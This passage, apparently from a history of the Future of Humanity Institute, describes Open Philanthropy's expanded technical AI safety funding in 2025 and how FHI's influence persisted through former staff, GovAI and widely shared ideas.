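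Technical research had become a much larger part of the AI programme. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical work on AI safety and planned to spend roughly $40 million on them within about five months, about as much as it had recommended for all AI risk work in 2017. FHI had never specialised in this kind of research.

Snyder-Beattie, the most senior link to FHI, worked on biosecurity rather than AI. He was still running the biosecurity programme in autumn 2025, when an Open Philanthropy newsletter mentioned his interview about cheap, low-tech defences against future pandemics. In the AI programme, FHI's remaining influence came through research staff such as Finnveden, through GovAI and the people it had trained, and through arguments that had become too widely shared to credit to one institute.
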